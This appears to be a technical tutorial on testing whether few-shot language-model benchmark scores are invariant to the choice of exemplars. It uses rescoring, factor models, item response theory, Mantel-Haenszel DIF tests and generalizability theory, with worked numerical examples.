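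If every output gets the same judge prompt, a judge that is slightly too strict will usually lower the scores for both exemplar sets. But the judge can create a false exemplar effect if its scores depend on style, for instance if one set leads to longer answers and the judge is more lenient with those. Testers can try a second judge prompt. Item response models, which the next section introduces, can help separate the judge's strictness from the quality of the answers.

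### Rescoring the stored outputs

To find out how much of an exemplar effect comes from scoring, a tester can run the same items with exemplar sets A and B, store the outputs, and score them with both the original parser and a judge. Because both methods score the same outputs, any difference between their results must come from the scoring.

Let *P* be the parser's score, *J* the judge's score and *u* the share of answers that are right but that the parser rejects. If the judge makes no mistakes and the parser never accepts a wrong answer, then *P* = *J* − *u*, and

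$$P_A - P_B = (J_A - J_B) + (u_B - u_A)$$

Suppose a model scores 80% with exemplar set A and 70% with set B under the parser, but 82% and 80% under the judge. The parser rejected correct answers to 2% of the items with A and 10% with B. Scoring therefore accounts for eight points of the ten-point drop, leaving two. On a 500-item test, those two points are a net change of ten answers, which could easily be chance, so the tester would need more exemplar sets to tell whether B is worse.

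Neither assumption is exactly true, so a person should read a sample of the outputs on which the parser and the judge disagree, preferably without knowing which exemplars produced them. The tester should also report how often the parser found no answer under each set of exemplars. Those failures should count as errors if the test is meant to measure whether a model follows a required format, but not if it is meant to measure mathematics.

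Likelihood scoring leaves no written answers to rescore, so the tester has to run the items again and have the model write its answers. Scoring these with both a parser and a judge would separate the two changes that Hua and colleagues made together. Any difference between the likelihood and parser scores would mainly reflect the switch to written answers, and any difference between the parser and judge scores would reflect the marking. For many published scores, nobody can even rescore the original answers, because evaluation software such as LM Evaluation Harness doesn't save outputs by default.

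## Testing invariance item by item

After a tester rescores the outputs to remove marking errors, the remaining difference in scores between two exemplar sets may come from all the items or only a few, and it may affect every model or only some. To find out, psychometricians mainly use multi-group factor analysis, which usually works with subtest scores, and tests for differential item functioning (DIF), which work with right and wrong answers to single items.

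### Fitting a series of factor models

Suppose 400 models take a mathematics test with ten subtests under exemplar sets A and B. The tester first fits the factor model with separate loadings and intercepts for A and B, then forces the loadings to be equal across the two sets, then the intercepts as well, and finally the residual variances. Each version is a special case of the one before, so it can't fit the data better. If it fits much worse, that level of invariance fails.

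Chi-square, the traditional measure of misfit, grows with the gap between the data and the model's predictions. It also grows with sample size, so in large samples, trivial differences are enough to reject a model. In 2002, Cheung and Rensvold simulated two groups to test 20 other fit measures. They recommended three whose changes don't depend on sample size or model complexity. The best known is the comparative fit index (CFI), which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for a model that fits no better than one in which the subtests are unrelated.

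In 2007, Chen proposed cut-offs that combine the CFI with two measures of error, RMSEA and SRMR. They apply to samples above 300, according to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*.

| What the tester forces to be equal | Signs of failure under Chen's cut-offs |
|---|---|
| Loadings | CFI falls by more than 0.01, and either RMSEA rises by more than 0.015 or SRMR by more than 0.03 |
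| Intercepts, then residual variances | The same, except that the limit for SRMR is 0.01 |

Whether a test finds invariance can depend on the measure of fit. *The relevance of basic psychological needs and subject interest as explanatory variables*, a German study of 2,662 students, used Chen's cut-offs to compare students who had dropped out with those who hadn't. Forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered the CFI only from 0.954 to 0.953, and the study concluded that its questionnaire was invariant. But chi-square rose by 43.7 for 12 restrictions, which gives a p-value below 0.001 on a plain chi-square test. Chi-square would have had to rise by about 185 to lower the CFI by 0.01. Meade, Johnson and Braddy, in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*, found that a much stricter limit, a CFI drop of 0.002, worked well in their simulations. The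 German data would pass that limit too.

These cut-offs are a doubtful guide for prompts. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe*, a study of a depression questionnaire, notes that none of the simulations behind such cut-offs had more than two groups. The cut-offs might work for comparing two exemplar sets, but nobody has shown that they work for comparing 50.

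The standard version also assumes that each group contains different people. If the same 400 models take the test under A and B, the tester should fit one statistical model with two abilities, one for each set, and let the residuals of each subtest correlate across sets, because a model that saw a lot of algebra in training will probably do unusually well on the algebra subtest both times. This version estimates the correlation between the two abilities, and a value well below 1 would mean that the two sets rank the models differently.

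### Difficulty and discrimination under each condition

Subtest scores can hide shifts that cancel out within a subtest. Item response theory (IRT) avoids this by modelling every item separately. In the two-parameter version, with *e* for the exemplar condition, the chance that model *m* answers item *j* correctly is

$$P(Y_{mje}=1)=\frac{1}{1+\exp[-a_{je}(\theta_m-b_{je})]}$$

Here θ is the model's ability. The difficulty *b* is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of answering the item correctly, and the discrimination *a* is how steeply that chance rises with ability. The item is invariant if *a* and *b* are the same under every condition.

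Suppose the quiz question about Italy has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 0 with set A. If set B raises the difficulty to 1, an average model's chance of answering correctly (θ = 0) drops from 50% to 27%, and a strong model's (θ = 2) drops from 88% to 73%. Psychometricians call this uniform DIF, because every model's chance falls. If set B instead halves the discrimination and leaves the difficulty at 0, the strong model's chance still drops from 88% to 73%, but a weak model's (θ = −2) rises from 12% to 27%. A tester who ran only strong models couldn't tell the two cases apart.

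The equation gives each model a single θ for all conditions, which suits an evaluator who defines the trait as the ability that a model's weights allow. If exemplars may also change the trait, each model needs a separate θ for each condition. The evaluator must then choose anchor items and assume that their difficulty is the same in every condition, so that the θ values are on one scale.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, tested items for differential item functioning (DIF) across translations rather than exemplars. They ran about 100 open models on the same questions in several languages. Their anchors were the quarter of items whose difficulty ranks varied least between languages. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, 48% of the non-anchor items showed significant DIF relative to English, averaged over ten languages. On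 a multilingual version of MMLU, the figure was 32%.

The average shift on the mathematics problems was 1.14 logits, the log-odds unit IRT uses for difficulty. That would lower a 50% chance of a correct answer to 24%. With 102 models, random error should produce apparent shifts of around 0.3 logits, so most of this shift is probably real. Unlike translation, though, changing the exemplars leaves the question itself intact, so exemplar effects may well be smaller.

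Dhar and colleagues tested only difficulty, because discrimination varied too much between languages to provide any anchors. Agreement between languages, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. Some of the items they flagged may therefore differ in discrimination rather than difficulty.

### A worked Mantel-Haenszel example

The Mantel-Haenszel procedure requires only counts. *Differential Item Functioning Among English Language Learners on a Large-Scale Mathematics Assessment* reports that Holland and Thayer applied it to DIF in 1988. The tester groups the models by ability, usually using total score, and compares the two conditions within each group. These are invented results for one item.

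| Models | Right with A | Wrong with A | Right with B | Wrong with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Stronger | 36 | 4 | 30 | 10 |

Among weaker models, the odds of a right answer are 1 to 1 with A and 1 to 3 with B, so the odds ratio is 3. Among stronger models the odds are 9 to 1 and 3 to 1, and the ratio is again 3. The procedure combines the levels into a common odds ratio. With *R* for right answers, *W* for wrong ones and *T* for all the answers at level *k*,

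$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\sum_k R_{Ak}W_{Bk}/T_k}{\sum_k W_{Ak}R_{Bk}/T_k}=\frac{\frac{20\times30}{80}+\frac{36\times10}{80}}{\frac{20\times10}{80}+\frac{4\times30}{80}}=\frac{12}{4}=3.0$$

A ratio of 1 would mean no DIF. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) converts the ratio to its delta scale, on which this item scores −2.35 × ln 3 = −2.58. A negative value means the item favours the reference condition, here set A. ETS sorts items into three categories, and *Psychometric properties of Leisure Satisfaction Scale (LSS)-short form* gives the limits in logits. A shift below 0.43 is negligible, and one above 0.64 is moderate to large. This item's shift is ln 3 = 1.10, so it belongs in the top category if the result is statistically significant.

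The item's result is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.007. However, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.4 to 6.4, and its lower end is within the negligible range. The p-value is also valid only if the tester picked this item in advance. Testing 500 items at the 5% level would produce about 25 false alarms even if the exemplars had no effect. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning* makes the same point about human tests, where many of the flags may be errors if only about 5% of the items are flagged.

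Comparing the conditions at each level of ability prevents a misleading result when different models take A and B. Suppose 60 weaker and 20 stronger models take A, and 20 weaker and 60 stronger models take B, with the success rates in the table. Then 60% answer correctly with A and 62.5% with B, so B looks easier even though it makes the item harder for both groups. The odds ratio within each level is still 3.

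The combined ratio can be near 1 even when an item has non-uniform DIF. If set B hurt weaker models as much as it helped stronger ones, the two effects could cancel, so testers should also look at each level separately.

### Repeated runs and matched models

The p-value of 0.007 assumes 160 independent answers. It would be wrong to get them by running a few models many times. In multiple-choice mode, ten identical runs contain no more information than one. If the model writes its answers with some randomness, its runs differ but are still strongly related. For *n* runs whose correlation is ρ, the variance of the average is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

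$$1+(n-1)\rho$$

Suppose each group of 40 answers came from four models run ten times each, with different models taking A and B, and ρ is 0.8. The factor is then 8.2, so the 40 answers in each group are worth about five independent ones, and the result is far from significant. Extra runs give a better estimate of how those models behave, but they don't show whether other models would do the same.

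Running the same models under both sets is better. Each model is then its own perfect match, and only the models that are right with one set and wrong with the other affect the comparison. If 80 models produced the counts in the table, 56 were right with A and 40 with B. If 24 of them were right only with A and eight only with B, the odds ratio is 24/8 = 3, and the p-value is still 0.007. But 17 and one would produce the same totals, with a ratio of 17 and a p-value of about 0.0001, so a tester who publishes only the totals leaves out the information needed to distinguish the two cases.

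This comparison measures the item's total shift, including any shift that all items share. To find out whether the item behaves differently from the rest, the tester still has to compare its shift with those of other items.

### Few models and easy items

Examination boards have thousands of test-takers and perhaps a hundred questions, while AI evaluators have far more items than models. Truong and Koyejo list a table of results for MMLU-Pro with 48 models and 12,257 items, and one for WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites, with 14 agents and 812 items.

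For an item with a discrimination of 1, a single right or wrong answer carries the most information about difficulty when the model has a 50% chance. Even then, if *N* models take each condition, the standard error of the difference in difficulty is

$$\sqrt{\frac{8}{N}}\ \text{logits}$$

With 48 models per condition, the standard error of the difference in an item's difficulty between two conditions is 0.41 logits, so a test would usually miss a shift of 0.64 logits, the ETS threshold for a large effect. An 80% chance of detecting that shift requires about 150 models per condition. *Beyond the Score*, an article on medical board exams, similarly recommends at least 200 people per group for human tests.

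*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that 12 models are enough for stable estimates of difficulty. The check left out one model at a time, which shows that no single model dominates the estimates, but not that 12 other models would produce the same ones. Ranking items roughly by difficulty is also much easier than estimating a small change in one item's difficulty. With one answer each from 12 models, the standard error of that change would be at least 0.82 logits.

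The calculation also assumes that the models are unrelated, and 150 fine-tuned versions of five base models provide far less information than 150 unrelated models. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, limited this problem by keeping at most five models per family from any one owner. They also selected items using models from one set of owners and tested the effect on rankings using models from other owners. These steps keep one prolific developer from dominating the results, but they don't create more independent models.

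Very easy items are another problem. If every model passes an item under both sets, the odds ratio is zero divided by zero and the tester learns nothing from the item. A real shift can also be hard to detect in an item that nearly every model passes, because one extra logit of difficulty lowers a 50% chance of passing by 23 points but a 98% chance by only three. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) describes a different problem with items that separate the models perfectly. The fit keeps improving as the curve gets closer to a vertical step, so the estimate of discrimination grows without limit.

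### Choosing what to match on

Matching models on their total scores works only if the DIF is balanced. *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees* explains that the method implicitly assumes that items favouring one group cancel out items favouring the other. Exemplars can easily break this assumption. Suppose set B makes 80 of 100 items one logit harder and does not affect the other 20. The average item becomes 0.8 logits harder, so a model that gets a given total with B is about 0.8 logits more able than one that gets the same total with A. After matching, the 80 affected items look only 0.2 logits harder and the 20 unaffected items look 0.8 logits easier, so the tester would flag the wrong items.

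Psychometricians try to avoid this by purification. They estimate DIF for all items, drop those with the most DIF from the matching score and repeat. Zheng and Yang used three rounds. Purification works when most items are sound, but in this case it would probably discard the 20 untouched items and keep the 80 that changed. Running the same models under both sets of prompt examples is safer, because the tester can see that 80 items became harder. No matching method can determine whether the test became harder or the models became weaker, which is the identification problem again.

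Matching models on a total score that mixes several traits also creates misleading flags. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 items from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. To limit false alarms, the study simulated 5,000 sets of results without DIF and flagged an item only if its DIF statistic exceeded the largest value in nearly every simulated set. Matching on the overall score flagged 13 items as favouring one developer's models. Only one flag remained after matching separately for direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text.

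Stewart and colleagues caution that the separate scores may have absorbed real differences between the developers, because the scores come from the same items. Models from one developer are also related, which may have inflated the original 13. Still, the same problem could arise when exemplars change. If worked solutions help with arithmetic but not with recall, matching on a mixed total would make arithmetic items seem to have DIF, when the exemplars had changed one of two abilities.

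It may be useful to group items by the letter of the correct answer. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, fitted an IRT model to the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 reasoning items. The IRT model places language models and items on a map, where a shorter distance means a better chance of a correct answer. Items with the same correct letter often ended up close together. Two versions of Mistral 7B had similar totals on 250 items about humorous edits to names (109 and 113 correct), but one led by about 30 points when the answer was A, and the other by about 35 points when it was C.

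In a separate experiment with 18 models, Luo and colleagues found that this grouping was stronger in the probabilities of the option letters than in those of the options' full text. Exemplars can also bias a model towards certain labels, as they did with GPT-3. A tester with 400 multiple-choice items could therefore group them by correct letter, with roughly 100 in each group, and test each group for a common shift. This would detect a label bias too small to show up in any single item.

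### PrismEval and the DOVE dataset

Comparing prompts two at a time becomes impractical when there are thousands. With 6,005 prompt configurations, there are about 18 million pairs. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, the thesis that introduced PrismEval, proposes one method for dozens of groups and another for thousands.

One method for comparing dozens of groups, such as countries in an international exam, estimates a differential item functioning (DIF) effect for every item in every group but shrinks the effects towards zero unless the data support them. It estimates each item's effects jointly, so evidence of DIF in one group makes the method more likely to detect DIF on the same item in another. In simulations, it detected small effects that simpler forms of shrinkage missed.

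PrismEval, the method for thousands of prompts, uses a random item-effect model. It estimates an effect for each feature of the prompt, such as the wording of the instruction, and treats what is left over for each item as a random draw. A simplified model of this kind is

$$\log\frac{P_{mjp}}{1-P_{mjp}}=\theta_m+\beta_{mp}-(b_j+u_{jp}),\qquad u_{jp}\sim N(0,\sigma_j^2)$$

β is the combined effect of prompt *p*'s features on model *m*, and *u* is the extra difficulty that the prompt gives item *j*. σ summarizes how much an item's difficulty varies across prompts, so the tester doesn't have to interpret 6,005 separate difficulties for each item. Suppose a model has a 50% chance on an item with a typical prompt. For most prompts, the chance would stay between 48% and 52% if σ is 0.1, but between 18% and 82% if σ is 1.5. The few ambiguous tasks that the thesis singled out would have a large σ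 in this statistical model.

In the thesis's simulations, the method recovered the true values accurately when there were enough prompt configurations. So having many prompts, which makes the older methods unworkable, helps this one. The finding that some models are more sensitive to prompts than others is solid for the five models studied, but five is too few to estimate how much this sensitivity varies across models in general, however many prompts are used.

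The results also provide little evidence about the choice or order of examples, because the data come from *DOVE*. In that paper, Habba, Arviv and colleagues collected 250 million answers to multiple-choice questions from 78 datasets by varying five features of the prompt.

| Feature | Number of versions |
|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | 13 |
| Separator between the options | 7 |
| Numbering of the options | 6 |
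| Order of the options | 6 |
| Exemplars | 2 (none or five) |

DOVE therefore varies mainly formatting and wording. It drew its exemplars at random, but it didn't treat different sets or orders as separate conditions, and it didn't corrupt any labels. PrismEval's findings are evidence that changing the prompt can break invariance, but they can't show how much reordering or swapping exemplars contributes.

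In DOVE, Habba and colleagues found that scores varied less across formats with five exemplars than with none, though scores still varied by more than 20 points on every dataset they plotted. The smaller variation makes sense if exemplars help a model read an unfamiliar layout. It also means that zero-shot and five-shot scores differ in precision as well as in average.

DOVE's most dramatic result is that the accuracy of OLMo, an open model with seven billion parameters, ranged from 1% to 99% on HellaSwag. This range may mostly reflect a preference for certain answer positions. One of the option orders puts the correct answer first in every question. A model that always picked the first option would score 100% with that order and 0% with an order that always put the correct answer last.

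The same analysis could be applied to a similar dataset that varies the exemplars, with the exemplar set, the order and the share of wrong labels as features. Computing time is an obstacle, since DOVE took about 5,000 GPU hours for models with at most eight billion parameters.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used a related design for judge models. They gave each judge the same texts with four versions of its prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. Their graded-response model extends IRT to ratings such as 1 to 5. The chance that text *j* gets a rating of at least *k* with prompt *p* is

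$$P(Y_{pj}\ge k)=\frac{1}{1+\exp[-\alpha_p(\theta_j-\beta_{pk})]}$$

Each text has one quality θ, and each prompt has its own discrimination α and thresholds β. If a reworded prompt makes the judge stricter, the thresholds rise and the estimated quality of the texts stays the same.

This design avoids the shortage of models because the texts take the place of test-takers, and a tester can collect hundreds of texts. A tester with only one model could adapt the design by treating exemplar sets as the raters and items as the things they rate, so that θ is how easy an item is for that model. This would show whether one set produces a different pattern of right and wrong answers from the others, but only for that model.

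### How strict the standard should be

On the strict view, a failed invariance test makes the comparison invalid, because nobody can tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the trait. Similarly, Stewart and colleagues want evidence that an AI benchmark score reflects a single attribute before anyone uses it to compare models. Test reviewers often require scalar invariance. Sočan notes that the European Federation of Psychologists' Associations' guidelines for reviewing tests allow users to compare raw scores across groups once a test has reached that level.

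The psychologists David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner object to requiring researchers to establish invariance before they compare groups. Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke deny that a valid comparison requires invariance. In their view, an item that is unusually hard for one group may belong to what the test should measure, so removing it changes the trait being measured. Their objection has some force for exemplars. If a tester dropped every item that exemplars make easier, the remaining items might mostly test simple recall, and the test would no longer measure reasoning.

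Partial invariance is a compromise that requires only some subtests to behave the same way under both exemplar sets. If eight of ten do, the tester uses those eight to put the models on a common scale and lets the loadings and intercepts of the other two differ between the sets. Reise and colleagues showed that a comparison can still be fair when the analysis handles items with DIF this way. The weakness is that the comparison depends on which subtests the tester picks as invariant.

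Approximate invariance allows every subtest to differ, as long as the differences are small and centre on zero. It therefore works better for many small, unrelated effects of wording, which mostly cancel out in the average score, than for a bias such as recency, which can push many items the same way.

Zheng and Yang's results suggest that the right standard depends on how large a difference the evaluator needs to detect. They rescored models on the half of each benchmark's items with the least DIF between model families such as Llama and Qwen. Across five benchmarks, only 2.5 to 4.2% of all comparisons between models from different families reversed. But on four of the five, 31 to 47% of the pairs originally within one point of each other reversed, compared with 11 to 25% for random selections of items of the same size and make-up.

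The groups in that study were model families, and DIF between exemplar sets could have larger or smaller effects. Still, the pattern supports the critics when gaps are large and the strict view when they are small. For example, an evaluator can tolerate some DIF if a model scores 20 points below a danger threshold, but not if it scores one point below.

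## Separating model, item and exemplar variation

DIF tests show which items shift when the exemplars change. An evaluator also needs to know how many points of error the choice of exemplars adds to a score, and how many exemplar sets are needed to make that error tolerable. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, provides estimates of both. It treats a score as a sample from all the scores the same model could have got under other acceptable conditions, and splits the variation among those scores by source.

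### A worked design

In psychometrics, the object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to tell apart. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models as graders, the object is language learners' written answers. In a few-shot test, it is the models. A facet is a testing condition that could just as well have been different, such as the exemplar set, the items or the judge.

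In the simplest useful design, every model takes the same test under every exemplar set. The score of model *m* with set *e* is then

$$X_{me}=\mu+\nu_m+\nu_e+\nu_{me}$$

Here μ is the overall average, ν with subscript *m* is how far the model is above or below it, and ν with subscript *e* is how much easier or harder the set makes the test for every model. The last term is the remainder, which includes how well the set suits that particular model and any noise. The variance of each ν term is a variance component.

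Suppose 20 models take a test under eight exemplar sets. The variance is 25.5 squared percentage points across the models' averages, 1.2 across the sets' averages, and 4 for the interaction between model and set. Each model's average covers eight sets, so the interaction adds 4/8 = 0.5 to the variance of those averages, and the model component is 25.5 − 0.5 = 25. Each set's average covers 20 models, so the interaction adds 4/20 = 0.2, and the exemplar component is 1.2 − 0.2 = 1. The standard deviation is therefore 5 points for differences between models, 1 point for the shifts that sets cause in all models together, and 2 points for the shifts they cause in each model separately.

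How much error this causes depends on what the score is for. For ranking models that all used the same sets, only the model-specific part counts, and psychometricians call this relative error. For comparing a model with a fixed mark, such as a danger threshold, the shared shift counts too, and the total is absolute error. With *n* exemplar sets, the two error variances are

$$\sigma^2_{\text{rel}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{me}}{n},\qquad \sigma^2_{\text{abs}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{me}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n}$$

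The coefficient is the model component divided by the sum of the model component and the error, so it lies between 0 and 1. With one exemplar set, the relative coefficient is 25/(25 + 4) = 0.86 and the absolute coefficient is 25/(25 + 5) = 0.83.

| Exemplar sets | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the gap between two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
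| 1 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 2.2 points | 2.8 points |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 1.6 points | 2.0 points |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |
| 8 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.8 points | 1.0 point |

The last column is the square root of twice the relative error variance, because each model contributes its own error. This calculation assumes both models used the same sets. If two laboratories each drew one set of their own, the shared shift would no longer cancel, and the standard error of the gap would be 3.2 points instead of 2.8.

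The split between 1 and 4 is invented, but the total is realistic. A variance of 5 is a standard deviation of 2.2 points, close to the average effect of swapping exemplar sets in *Order Matters*. The split implies that two models' scores correlate at only 0.2 across sets, which is consistent with the mostly low correlations in the few studies that have measured them.

Eight sets give an imprecise estimate of the exemplar component, with a 95% confidence interval that would run from about 0.3 to 4.8. Kishore's estimate of the prompt component from four prompts in simulated data is also imprecise, at 0.053 with an interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten prompts, since prompts are easy to add.

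The coefficients also depend on which models take part. If the 20 models were all near the frontier and differed by a standard deviation of only 2 points, the relative coefficient for one set would fall from 0.86 to 0.50, even though the exemplars caused as much error as before. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of benchmarks that use a judge model, Anand (2026) therefore prefers to report the minimum detectable difference, which is 1.96 times the standard error of the gap. In the example, it is 5.5 points with one set and 2.0 with eight. Despite its name, a true gap of exactly that size would be statistically significant only about half the time.

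### What more items cannot fix

An evaluator who wants a more precise score will usually add questions. To see how much this helps, the items have to become a facet as well. With *I* items and *n* exemplar sets, the relative error variance is

$$\sigma^2_{\text{rel}}=\frac{\sigma^2_{mi}}{I}+\frac{\sigma^2_{me}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{mie}}{I\,n}$$

The first term reflects models being unusually good or bad at particular items. It matters only if the evaluator wants to generalize to other items of the same kind, and running more exemplar sets doesn't reduce it. The middle term is the model-specific shift that affects many items together. It does not contain *I*, so a longer test doesn't reduce it, as with the shared order effects described earlier. The last term reflects individual answers that flip when the exemplars change.

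Suppose the test in the example has 500 items, and the 4 squared points consist of 3 from the shared shift and 1 from individual flips. With 5,000 items, the flips would contribute 0.1. The standard error of the gap between two models would fall from 2.8 points to 2.5, but the evaluation would need ten times as many model responses. Eight exemplar sets with the original 500 items would reduce the standard error to 1.0 with eight times as many responses. With one exemplar set, the relative coefficient could not exceed 25/(25 + 3) = 0.89, however many items the evaluator added.

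Anand derived this ceiling for judge models and measured it with 350,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended prompts, the ceiling with a single judge was 0.80 for a pool of six current judge models and 0.60 when the pool also contained a weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. Under MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, two judges with 30 items were about as reliable as one judge with 77 items. The same algebra applies to exemplars, but the effect sizes may be quite different.

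Anand also found that improving the instructions could work better than averaging over more judges. Replacing a generic 0–5 rubric with MT-Bench's template, scale and reference answers cut the number of judges needed for a coefficient of 0.8 from 18 to 3. For few-shot tests, the equivalent would be fixing a bad parser before adding more exemplar sets.

Repeating a run with the same exemplars doesn't reduce the shared shift. In Kishore's simulated data, repeated runs of one configuration had agreement coefficients of 0.91 to 0.94. But when the choice of prompt and grader counted as error, the coefficient for a single run was 0.74, and five repetitions raised it only to 0.78. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* explains that repeated answers to each item under each condition are still needed to tell whether an answer flipped because of the exemplars or because the model's output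 is partly random. Each repetition must generate a new response. In Anand's study, 99.8% of repeated requests at first returned a stored copy of the earlier response, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) provides an estimate from a setting closer to exemplars. Messing compared 17 models under six harnesses (scaffolds) on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The model-specific effect of the harness had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so its variance was about 12, three times the combined figure of 4 in the worked example. The leaderboard's intervals, which reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks, separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none when the harness effect is included.

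Adding items can make a published confidence interval more misleading. Suppose a model in the example scores 80% when tested with one exemplar set. The usual 95% interval, which reflects only the sampling of items, would contain the model's average over all acceptable exemplar sets about 81% of the time with 500 items and about 41% of the time with 5,000. The interval narrows, but its centre is still off by whatever the exemplars contributed. Messing had judge models score pairs of answers that people had voted on in Chatbot Arena, and found the same pattern in simulations with these data. Intervals based on one judge and one prompt were reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the right value only 78% of the time.

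Adding items is sometimes still the best use of an evaluation budget. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, with 200 questions and four prompt wordings, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the estimated score. Messing's procedure therefore added questions until it had used them all, and only then added other wordings. At large budgets, its error was about half that of a procedure that used every question but only one wording.

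### Which prompts are interchangeable

A variance component is only meaningful for a stated set of acceptable conditions, which generalizability theory calls the universe of admissible observations. In Messing's MMLU analysis, accuracy with the four prompt wordings ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and the wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the estimated score. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so the software cut off many responses before the model had answered. If Messing had included this prompt and marked those responses wrong, the share of variance due to wording would have been 70% instead of 2.7%.

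Messing excluded it under a rule that alternative prompts must have the same task or rubric, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and way of scoring. This seems right for MMLU, because a cut-off response is poor evidence of what the model knows. But an evaluator who looks at the results first could misuse the rule to make any test seem stable, by excluding the prompts that changed the scores. Kishore suggests having two experts confirm that the prompts are equivalent before anyone collects data, which would prevent this.

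Researchers disagree about how broad the universe should be. Kishore allows the requested output format to vary, while Messing keeps the answer format fixed. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) goes further and treats a basic prompt, a step-by-step reasoning prompt and one that imitates document retrieval as samples from one universe of common strategies. Messing would treat direct answers and step-by-step reasoning as separate conditions, because switching between them may change what the test measures. The broad universe suits claims about how a model performs for users who prompt it in different ways, but it is a poor choice for estimating error in a standardized test because it counts the benefit of reasoning as noise.

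None of these three sources varied the exemplars, but Messing's rule leads to much the same standard as parallel forms, under which exemplar sets drawn at random from one pool are interchangeable. An evaluator can also test sets with wrong labels or a different style of answer, but these are not interchangeable with the random draws, so the evaluator should report their results separately and not average them with the rest.

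A laboratory can also treat its exemplars as fixed. If it always uses the same five and makes no claim about any others, how well those five suit a particular model is part of what the score measures, not error. Kishore's coefficient for four prompts and three grader models rose from 0.93 to 0.98 when the graders were treated as fixed. Kishore considers the higher figure legitimate only for claims about those three graders. For exemplars, the equivalent claim would be that one model beats another when both see these five examples, which is rarely what a reader wants to know.

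### Fresh exemplars for every item

Running a test under eight exemplar sets takes eight times as much compute as running it once. Li, Wu and colleagues proposed instance-level randomization, which reduces the same error with less compute by drawing new exemplars for every item.

It works because of the covariance between items. With Y again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the variance of the score *S* over *I* items is

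$$\mathrm{Var}(S)=\frac{1}{I^2}\left[\sum_{j}\mathrm{Var}(Y_j)+2\sum_{j<k}\mathrm{Cov}(Y_j,Y_k)\right]$$

The covariance is positive when two items tend to become easier or harder together. Even tiny covariances add up, because a test with 500 items has 124,750 pairs.

For a given model and a fixed list of items, split the effect of exemplar set *e* on item *j* into a part *s(e)* that moves every item equally and a part *u* that is specific to the item and unrelated between items. If items *j* and *k* both follow set *e*, they share *s(e)*, and their covariance is the variance of *s*. If item *k* follows a different set *e′*, drawn independently, then *s(e)* and *s(e′)* are unrelated and the covariance is zero. The variance of the score across repetitions of the whole procedure is therefore

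$$\text{one shared set: }\ \sigma_s^2+\frac{\sigma_u^2}{I}\qquad\qquad \text{fresh sets: }\ \frac{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_u^2}{I}$$

In the worked example, the shared part of the variance for one model is 1 + 3 = 4 squared points, and the item-specific part adds 1 with 500 items. Using one shared set of examples for all items gives a variance of 5, while drawing a fresh set for each item gives 4/500 + 1, or about 1.01. Fresh sets therefore reduce the standard deviation of the score from 2.2 points to 1.0, and the standard error of the gap between two models from 2.8 to 1.4. Shared sets would need four runs per model to measure the gap as precisely. The average score is the same with both methods because they sample from the same pool.

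How much this helps depends on how much of the variation is shared. If exemplars only flipped individual answers at random, the variance of *s* would be zero and both formulas would give the same result.

Li, Wu and colleagues measured the reduction in runs in an experiment that also varied the task description, prompt format and option labels. The usual method of changing one factor between runs needed about 6.5 runs to bring the standard deviation of the average score down to 2 points, while theirs needed about three. Part of the reduction came from varying several factors at once, which helped even without fresh draws for every item.

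They also repeated their calculation of wrong rankings for true gaps from 0 to 40 points and summarized the results as the area under that curve. When they drew new exemplars for every item, the area fell from 0.088 to 0.045 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 0.088 to 0.046 on MMLU-Pro. The improvement was smaller on HellaSwag (0.065 to 0.049) and Winogrande (0.046 to 0.041).

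Their direct evidence on covariance is harder to interpret. The average correlation between items fell from 0.457 to 0.119 on HellaSwag and from 0.177 to 0.091 on Winogrande, as the derivation predicts. But with the item variance of 0.204 they report, an average correlation of 0.457 would give HellaSwag scores a standard deviation of about 30 points across runs, and they found only 2 to 4 points for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They may have averaged the absolute values of the correlations, which would inflate the result. The correlations probably did fall, but the size of the drop is doubtful.

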